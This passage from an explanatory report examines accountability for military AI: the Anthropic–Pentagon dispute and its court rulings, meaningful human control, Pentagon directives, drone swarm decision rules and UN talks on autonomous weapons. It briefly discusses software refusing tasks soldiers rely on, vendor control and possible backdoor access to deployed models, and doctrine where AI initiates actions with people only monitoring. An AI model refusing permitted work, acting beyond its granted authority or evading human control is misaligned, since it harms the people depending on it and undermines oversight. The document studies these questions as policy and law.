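
In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He presented the limits as based on the company's knowledge of its models, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February 2026 he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

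Hegseth had set out the opposing position in a 9 January memorandum, which required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers and they "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits.

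At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The war against Iran began the next day. In March, Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reported that the military was still using Claude in the war every day.

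Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She also held that the first law did not apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which did not describe a supplier insisting in good faith on the terms of its contract.

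The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Anthropic fitted this description because it trains restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not written for contractors that openly enforce their restrictions.

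Both rulings stand because the courts were applying different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can use it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed this request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, but the court had not announced a decision by late November.

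### Does setting limits make a supplier responsible?

Both courts had to describe how much control Anthropic had over Claude, and moral responsibility depends partly on control. Neither had to decide who would answer if Claude helped to kill the wrong people. Judge Lin emphasised that the company had no access to the installed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

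A company that trains a model controls much of how the model will behave, and should answer for faults it could have found by testing. It does not control which file an officer opens, and writing two prohibitions into a contract gives it little more control over what the officer does if it can't tell when someone breaks them.

The prohibitions do show what the company knew. If Anthropic believes Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it has to tell the customer, and the emails did so clearly. If the Pentagon had then used Claude to choose targets alone anyway, most of the blame for the resulting errors would have passed to the Pentagon. Sparrow argues that blame shifts this way when makers warn their customers. A supplier that suspected the same problem and kept quiet to win the contract would deserve much more of the blame.

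If building restrictions into a model can make its developer a supply chain risk, the appeals court's ruling could discourage developers from including them, even ones that would have prevented mistakes. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports a related argument from Anthropic's lawyers that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

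None of this would have helped the patients in the clinic. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that attack without human approval, and a commander had approved that strike, as officers reportedly did at Minab. A supplier worried about such cases would need different terms, such as a minimum time for reviewing each file, and a way to check whether the army was following them.

### Should an elected government accept a supplier's limits?

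Hegseth had a reasonable point about vetoes. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that forbids two uses today might forbid a third during a war. Soldiers could also die if software refused a task they were counting on it to do.

This is a good argument against hidden or changeable limits, but a weaker one against limits that both sides agreed to in advance by contract. A government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, and Channel 4 News reported that OpenAI had provided replacement tools the day after the break. Judge Lin also considered the Pentagon free to choose its supplier, but objected to the punishment. If only one company could supply something essential, its terms would be much closer to a veto, and the government would have a stronger case for overriding them.

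"Any lawful use" also restricts the department less than it seems to, because the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor interviewed by Channel 4 News, thinks the moral boundaries should come from international humanitarian law, not from Amodei or the department. But that law contains no test of whether a particular model is reliable enough to select targets, and it barely applies to domestic surveillance of Americans.

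Congress could settle the matter for the United States by writing such limits into law or explicitly declining to. Its rules would bind every supplier equally, and voters who disagreed with them would know whom to vote out.

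## How can a chain of command be arranged so that someone answers for each decision?

Legislators can ban certain military uses of software, but they will not be in the headquarters when the file on the clinic arrives. The army itself has to arrange its work so that each decision, from buying the software to ordering the strike, belongs to a particular person who knows enough to make it.

Campaigners and many governments call the goal *meaningful human control*, often without explaining what would make control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. On this theory, a person is responsible only if the process that produces their decision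 responds to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would normally have changed the decision. The process must also be the person's own, which it isn't if someone has brainwashed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

### Tracking and tracing

Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition, a system's behaviour has to vary with the facts that matter and with the reasons of the people behind it. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held, roughly, that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The condition requires more than right answers, because a method can produce them for reasons that will soon stop working. They mention a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from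 those of huskies by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The headquarters' software relied on phones in much the same way. It ranked real command posts near the top of the list, but it ranked a clinic just as highly when fighters only went there to have their wounds dressed. To track what the commander cared about, it would have had to rank the clinic low despite the phones there. The condition does not require perfect reliability, and people have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose. Two armies could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether this software was good enough.

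The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with the collision-avoidance systems in airliners. Pilots normally defer to such a system in a split-second emergency, so they have to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be to blame for a resulting crash. Responsibility may pass back to engineers or inspectors if they failed at their own jobs. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

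A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the ranking software performed perfectly in this city, but through patterns nobody understood, and everyone at the headquarters considered its workings the company's concern. It would track the commander's reasons, but nobody could tell when it would stop. Now suppose an officer knows that the software confuses clinics with command posts, expects to be blamed for the result, and uses it anyway because he has nothing better. The decision can easily be traced to him, but his accountability does not make the clinic any safer.

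Tracing also fails if the person who understands a machine's limits is not the one who feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits but consider the commanders responsible for using the machine, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the machine. Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike, when some military staff reportedly expected Palantir's software to perform checks that the company's contract left to them.

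A system can meet the two conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, since the weapon does what he wants and he is plainly to blame. The conditions also do not guarantee that the right person gets the blame. The analyst might understand the software well and fully expect to be punished for its errors without having any power to change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do want people who can prevent harm, but an army that applied their definition mechanically could pick her, so anyone it names as responsible also needs the authority to refuse.

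The definition bears on an old argument about whether a person must approve each attack. Peter Asaro and others think that someone must, shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedure before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take it over and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Even if a procedure requires a general to know all this, it may not give him any way to find out.

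### Before the software arrives

The general depends on work that other people should have done earlier, starting with *legal review*. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A review makes at least one lawyer responsible for considering the risk to clinics before the army uses the weapon. But an army may decide that software for ranking buildings is not a weapon and needs no review, or it may review one version and use another.

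Reviewers also need to be able to reject a request. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish each weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request has to provide a signed explanation, and the request then goes to a joint task force. Speed is easier to justify here than for the ranking software, because the intended targets are drones and the memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons. Requiring reasons for a refusal is sensible in itself, but if officials can approve a weapon with less explanation than they need to reject it, they will tend to approve it, for the same reason that the commander tends to sign his files.

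*Testing* removes the excuse of ignorance, provided it checks for the right thing. Suppose the software wrongly gives a high rank to 5% of hospitals, and its errors are independent. A test on 10 hospitals would show no errors about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). The developer would need to test 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A commander therefore learns very little from a report that the software "passed testing" unless he also knows how many hospitals were tested.

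The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and requires the armed services to monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings make further tests necessary. Projects do not always have such plans. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI.

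Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the department about these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February, and was unlikely to fill the rest. An army can't expect its officials to ask the right questions when it has so few people to teach them.

### Who has to sign

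*Named approval* is meant to prevent the problem of many hands. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

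These officials have enough power to refuse. They must also review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is a sensible way to handle machines that learn, but somebody has to notice the change and judge that it is big enough to require a new review.

Several kinds of weapons do not need the three signatures. The most important are weapons in which an operator always selects the targets, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. An official still has to document why an exemption applies. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

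More importantly for the clinic, the Department of Defense directive applies only to weapons. The three officials would have had to approve a drone that chose the clinic as a target by itself, but the headquarters would not have needed their approval to use software that ranked the clinic as a target for a commander, even if he approved nearly everything the software recommended.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and commands other weapons without an operator. This would cover the ranking software if the army connected it directly to drones, but not if the commander still had to sign. The proposal is sound for the cases it covers, because the software would make the decision to attack, whichever drone carried the bomb. But to cover the headquarters as it was, the rule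 would have to apply to software that recommends targets, whether or not a person approves them.

The directive may soon change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public.

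In a letter to the Pentagon, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would protect American troops from their own side's autonomous weapons. The memorandum, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, makes commanders at every level personally accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance, but none of those duties would have protected the clinic.

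Outsiders can hardly judge how well the current system works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review. The three signatures may help an internal inquiry, but nobody outside the department can see them, so they do little for the families. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed a serious effort to govern these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

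Britain's rules cover more systems. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, so it would include software that only advises. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This makes a named person responsible for overseeing AI, but an officer who oversees every AI project in an organisation cannot know much about one building's file. Australia's defence department adopted an AI policy in March 2026. Australia had already described its controls as a series of stages in a 2019 paper for talks on autonomous weapons. The stages run from the legal framework and design, through training and limits on use, to evaluation afterwards. They are useful mainly if officials at each stage pass on what they learned. Otherwise the developer's warning about hospitals might never reach the commander.

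NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an American defence official who said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests "with the human operator and the chain of command". The official also said that a human operator had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard, and much of it sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. If the public believes that an operator always decides, it will blame the operator first when something goes wrong.

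The operator's role may shrink further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. A chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems and that clear ethical guidelines are necessary, but it does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be true of current systems even if the doctrine is preparing for others, so the department still has time to decide who will answer for an attack that a person only monitored.

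### At the headquarters

*Limits on targets, area and duration* matter most for autonomous weapons, because they determine how much the officer who launches one can foresee. Suppose a weapon hunts troop carriers in a region where, on average, one school bus that it would mistake for a troop carrier appears per 100 square kilometres each hour. If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for an hour, it will meet 0.1 buses on average. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it will meet an average of six. The weapon is equally unreliable in both cases, but in the second the officer could be almost certain that it would meet a bus, and he has to answer for that.

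Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. These limits work less well if civilians move into the permitted area after launch. Limits can also keep a machine out of situations it cannot handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a military can likewise restrict a weapon that cannot recognise civilians to the open sea.

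Decision-support software needs different limits, such as a maximum age for its information. A building might drop off the target list unless an analyst has compared its entry with a recent photograph in the past six months. At Minab, such a rule would have required someone to look at the school again. The rule would fail if staff with thousands of entries to renew approved them without checking, so the analyst should have to attach the photograph.

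*Training* has to give people both knowledge and a sense that the outcome is theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a strict legal duty does not give an army meaningful control if poorly trained commanders do not feel that the machine's actions are their own. A course could show the commander how the ranking software fails, including a few clinics that it listed. But a little training may mostly increase his trust in the software. It also lets his superiors produce his course certificate after a disaster and blame him, even if the file contained nothing that would have let him use what he had learned.

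The *interface* is meant to let the commander explain his decision. The Department of Defense directive requires that trained operators can easily understand the display, see what the system is doing and know how to switch its functions off. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. These are good requirements for a machine, but the commander also has to understand the building. The first page of the file should show the date of the latest photograph, that all the evidence comes from phones, and what nobody has checked, such as the hospital register.

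The software could also hide its score until the officer has written down his own view. In the experiments on overreliance, many people deferred even after giving their own answer, so this would not stop him from changing his mind for a bad reason, but it would leave a record that he had changed it. A page full of warnings is also a problem, because an officer who sees the same yellow box on 200 files a day will stop reading it.

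The commander also needs *time to refuse*, which depends on the superior who sets the pace. A superior who wants 200 files a day properly reviewed must supply enough reviewers or accept fewer files. Any file that nobody has properly reviewed should lapse without a strike. The superior could still evade this rule by counting a file as reviewed once someone has opened it, so he should have to sign an order stating how many files he expects, how many people will read them and how long each will have. If the commander then overlooks a clinic, an inquiry can compare what he did with what the order made possible.

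### After the strike

Logs help close the accountability gaps. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article about drone swarms, Burak Oktenli writes that a good log would show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what the conclusion was based on, and whether it fluctuated before it became final. Staff must not be able to alter the record afterwards.

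Even a complete log contains only what the system registered. An enemy who feeds a system false information over several weeks can mislead it while its records remain consistent. No enemy deceived the software about the clinic, but its log would have the same weakness. It could show that the phones were there and that the software processed their data correctly, but not that their owners were patients. An inquiry therefore needs the original data, its source, and the name of the person who last checked it.

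It also needs to know which software was running. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an American instruction on using AI to write software, in force since 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test the software. This should make it easier to trace a programming error to its source. But these records cannot replace a record of which model ranked the clinic that night, because a targeting program may retrain itself long after its developers have delivered the code.

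The last measure is an *investigation with consequences*, and the others are much less useful without it. Someone outside the headquarters should be able to start one, because the commander has an interest in avoiding it. The report should be due a fixed time after the strike, so that a ministry cannot postpone it as the Pentagon can with Minab.

The investigators should have to give the families an explanation, and they need the authority to suspend the software until its fault is explained. The analyst should not lose her career over her note if she recorded the ambulances honestly, but the general should lose his if he knew that the hospital tests had gone badly and allowed the software anyway. Investigators from the same army may still protect him, and a good log doesn't prevent this unless someone outside the army can read it.

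### Drones that decide together

In a drone swarm, the person who wrote the software may have settled who decides long before the launch. Swarms are already used on a small scale. The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used AI-powered swarms more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and struck them with no human involved in the final decision. Ukraine has not officially confirmed his account.

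The Lieber Institute article distinguishes three ways of organising a swarm, all based on patterns that Oktenli sees in the war in Ukraine:

- *Everyone confirms.* The group attacks only when every drone has met its own targeting threshold. Small Ukrainian teams worked much like this early in the war, with people confirming the targets, so an investigator can follow a chain of recorded human decisions.
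- *Enough get through.* A large group succeeds if enough of its drones reach their targets, and planners accept that many won't. No single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful, so investigators have to reconstruct what the group did.
- *One leads.* The other drones follow a lead drone. An investigator can start with the person who set the leader's instructions, but an enemy who deceives the leader deceives the whole group.

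The rule that drones use to decide together whether to attack can greatly affect how often they make a mistake. In a simplified example, five drones see a school bus, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a troop carrier. If all five must agree, they attack the bus once in 100,000 cases. If at least three must agree, they attack it about once in 117 cases. If they all follow one leader, they attack it once in 10.

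A commander might still dislike requiring all five drones to agree. If each recognises a real troop carrier 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five recognise it only 59% of the time, whereas a majority does so 99% of the time. The majority rule would then be a good compromise, but drones that run the same software will tend to make the same mistakes. If something about this bus fools one of them, it will probably fool them all, so the risk of mistaking it for a troop carrier is close to 10% under every rule.

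The person who chose the rule had to assume something about how much the drones' errors would overlap. Lawyers can question that person even if they cannot reconstruct the last seconds before the bus exploded. Oktenli therefore wants the legal review of a weapon to cover this rule, and wants the reviewer to be able to identify where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. Commanders' legal advisers also need to understand the rule in practical terms.

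He thinks that engineers, in designing the swarm, fix the point at which a human decides. This is right for a swarm with a single mode, since a commander can't claim afterwards to have made a decision that the design didn't require. But if a swarm has several modes, the officer who selects one at launch also makes a choice, and should have to record it. For example, if one mode lets the swarm attack without anyone confirming the target, the engineer answers for offering that mode and the officer for using it near a road where school buses run.

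### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even under a carefully arranged chain of command, machines can cause deaths that nobody could have foreseen. Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check" for such deaths, in which a volunteer of high standing gains the prestige of an office and in return accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. The volunteer needs no causal connection to the deaths beyond this agreement.

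That last feature makes the volunteer look like a willing scapegoat. He answers for machines he didn't control, and the people who did control them may face lighter consequences because he has already agreed to take the blame. His consent helps, but an ambitious colonel isn't very free to refuse if he knows that refusing will end his career.

The proposal becomes fairer if the army attaches conditions. The officer must see the test results before signing and be able to refuse without penalty. He needs the power to restrict the software or switch it off for as long as his signature is in effect. He should promise only what can fairly be expected of him: explaining the strike to the families, arranging compensation and, if necessary, giving up his post. His signature should not release the developer or anyone else from their own responsibility.

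These conditions give him real control over whether the army uses the software, so he is no longer signing a blank cheque. His position resembles another example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a person settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person can't control how the coin lands, but knowingly chose to rely on it and so can't blame it for the result. Likewise, an officer who has read that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and still allows the software, is responsible for the decision to take that risk.

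The signature would also be useful before any strike, because if no well-informed officer is willing to sign, the army has reason to doubt its software. When the post changes hands, the new holder should have to read the results and sign again, since otherwise the only person who accepted responsibility for the clinic may have retired two years earlier.

### The clinic's list of owners

In the headquarters described so far, nobody was clearly responsible for deciding where the software could be used or how fast people had to review its output. A clearer arrangement might make a general above the commander responsible for both decisions.

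| Decision | Who answers for it | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy software to rank buildings | Procurement official | Permitted uses; legal review; reasons for choosing this product |
| Release a version | Developer's named head of safety | Number of hospitals tested; known faults; training data |
| Allow its use in this city | General | Error rate accepted; limits; date on which permission expires |
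| Set the number of files a day | General | Number of reviewers; minutes per file |
| Put a building forward | Analyst | Sources opened; date of the latest photograph; evidence against |
| Advise on the law | Legal adviser | Written advice; information that was missing |
| Approve the strike | Commander | View before seeing the score; time spent; reasons for approving |
| Carry out the attack | Aircrew commander | Video; anything that did not match the file |
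| Keep using the software after an error | Senior officer outside this chain of command | Cause of the error; changes made; explanation given to the families |

Each of these people must be able to refuse. The analyst can decline to put forward a building she has no photograph of, and the procurement official can decline to buy software whose makers won't disclose their tests. If a superior overrules one of them, the superior's name replaces theirs in that row.

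The list could easily turn into paperwork that staff complete after the decision. An inspector could discourage this by picking a few files each month and asking the people named in them to explain what they did. The nine records are also of limited use in an emergency, when a crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The owners then have to make most of the decisions beforehand, when they set the limits on what the crew may attack.

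The clinic was on a planned list, so the headquarters could have filled in every row. The developer would have had to write down how many hospitals the company had tested, and the general would have had to sign an order for 200 files at 90 seconds each.

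## What have governments agreed about human responsibility?

Since 2019, governments have repeatedly endorsed the principle that people cannot transfer their responsibility for using a weapon to a machine. However, no international agreement requires an army to record who is accountable for each of the nine decisions.

They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the treaty's members agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over. The members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block or weaken a text that nearly all the others want.

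### One sentence since 2019

In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command.

Under the principle, a general whose autonomous weapon has attacked a school bus can't escape responsibility by blaming the weapon. But the principle doesn't specify which human is responsible, so a government could comply by declaring that its commanders are always responsible and changing nothing else.

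The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), is more specific. Under part V, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for "their decisions" about these weapons. In the bus example, the officer's decision was to let the weapon search a large area for six hours.

Part V also says that states "must" ensure individual accountability in line with their obligations under humanitarian law, take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. They "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

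After the attack on the bus, the state would therefore have to investigate. It would not have to keep a log, name the official who accepted the weapon's error rate or tell the children's parents anything. An inquiry like the Pentagon's into Minab, with a report kept inside the ministry, might well be enough to meet that obligation.

In the group's last week of talks, few delegations objected to the sentence itself. In the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Peru supports it and Mozambique adds that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. The paragraphs on suppressing and investigating violations were more contentious. In a session recorded by the United Nations the next morning, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said he had amended both to reflect states' differing obligations.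 He had also shortened the paragraph on investigations to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of Friday, 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states supported it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that when in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he listed among its agreed elements measures on responsibility and accountability and a requirement of control and human judgement.

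### The words that disappeared

The adopted report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch. The July draft had required all four. A speaker from Nottingham University gave the delegations definitions of these terms, which the United Nations recorded. A weapon is *predictable* if people can anticipate how it will behave in foreseeable conditions, and *reliable* if it is likely to function correctly. It is *explainable* if people can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour, and *traceable* if someone keeps a record of these so that others can reconstruct what happened.

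Britain pointed out that "traceable" is a technical term, which generally means that the data and logic behind an output can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable person. But an inquiry usually needs that reconstruction to find the person. If the records show that the weapon's software classified a bus as a troop carrier with only 55% confidence, and that an officer had lowered the threshold for attacking from 90% to 50% that morning, investigators know whom to question. Without the records, the officer can blame the software and the developer can blame the officer's settings.

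A weapon's predictability affects what the officer could have known. If nobody had to establish beforehand how the weapon behaves near a school, it is much harder to reject his claim that he did not know.

The four words were removed in stages. Britain suggested dropping "traceable" and keeping "explainable". The chair's next draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", and Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots both objected to that removal. All four words had been removed by the time the group adopted the report.

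Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. Some governments wanted changes because the text used terms that, as the chair put it, are not agreed in humanitarian law and have no shared interpretation. Others, including the United Arab Emirates, had asked how predictable or reliable a weapon would need to be. The American delegation said its main concern was technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when something was not a legal principle. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, did not want wording on weapons reviews that came from it.

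No weapon is perfectly predictable, so it is reasonable to ask for a standard. Australia, France and Japan answered that request by putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the four words. Humanitarian law already depends on terms as loose as "feasible" and "excessive", so imprecision seems a weak reason for deleting those words altogether.

No treaty on the conduct of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but Utrecht University's delegation argued that attackers can't take precautions or judge proportionality unless they can foresee what their weapon will do. Ukraine, which has more experience of these weapons than most countries, said it was common sense that any responsible user would care whether a weapon was predictable and reliable.

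The Utrecht delegation also thought that much of the substance would remain without the labels. A rule against using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate in effect requires predictability. According to its chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the text, so the delegation proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. This would have been a small burden on armies and helped investigators a great deal, but the chair then shortened that paragraph.

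Human Rights Watch lists other cuts. The report no longer mentions design and development, although the 2019 principle covered the whole life cycle and the chair still describes measures for various stages of it. Without that mention, an inquiry into the bus could have less support in the text for questioning the developer. The report also refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. That could matter to families, because human rights law gives some of them a way to challenge an investigation, as in the Kunduz tanker case.

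### Two more years

The report left the decision on what to do next to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), which monitors disarmament talks. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

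Austria argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the questions the experts had left open. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The Red Cross also wanted a binding treaty, one that went beyond the experts' text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. That is much less likely with a tank.

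Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could even reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. The United States also opposed new binding rules because it considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. China supported developing rules for emerging technologies but wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

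Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The proposal failed, and the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's reporting, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, which ran through the night.

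The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both are right, because the mandate permits a treaty but the same governments can still block one in 2028.

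### Votes in New York

Consensus does not bind the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over Russian and American objections. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not create law, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them first:

| Year | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstained |
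|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completed elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 | – | – |

The 2026 figure, reported by Anews, comes from a Red Cross statement that mentions only the supporters. Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third.

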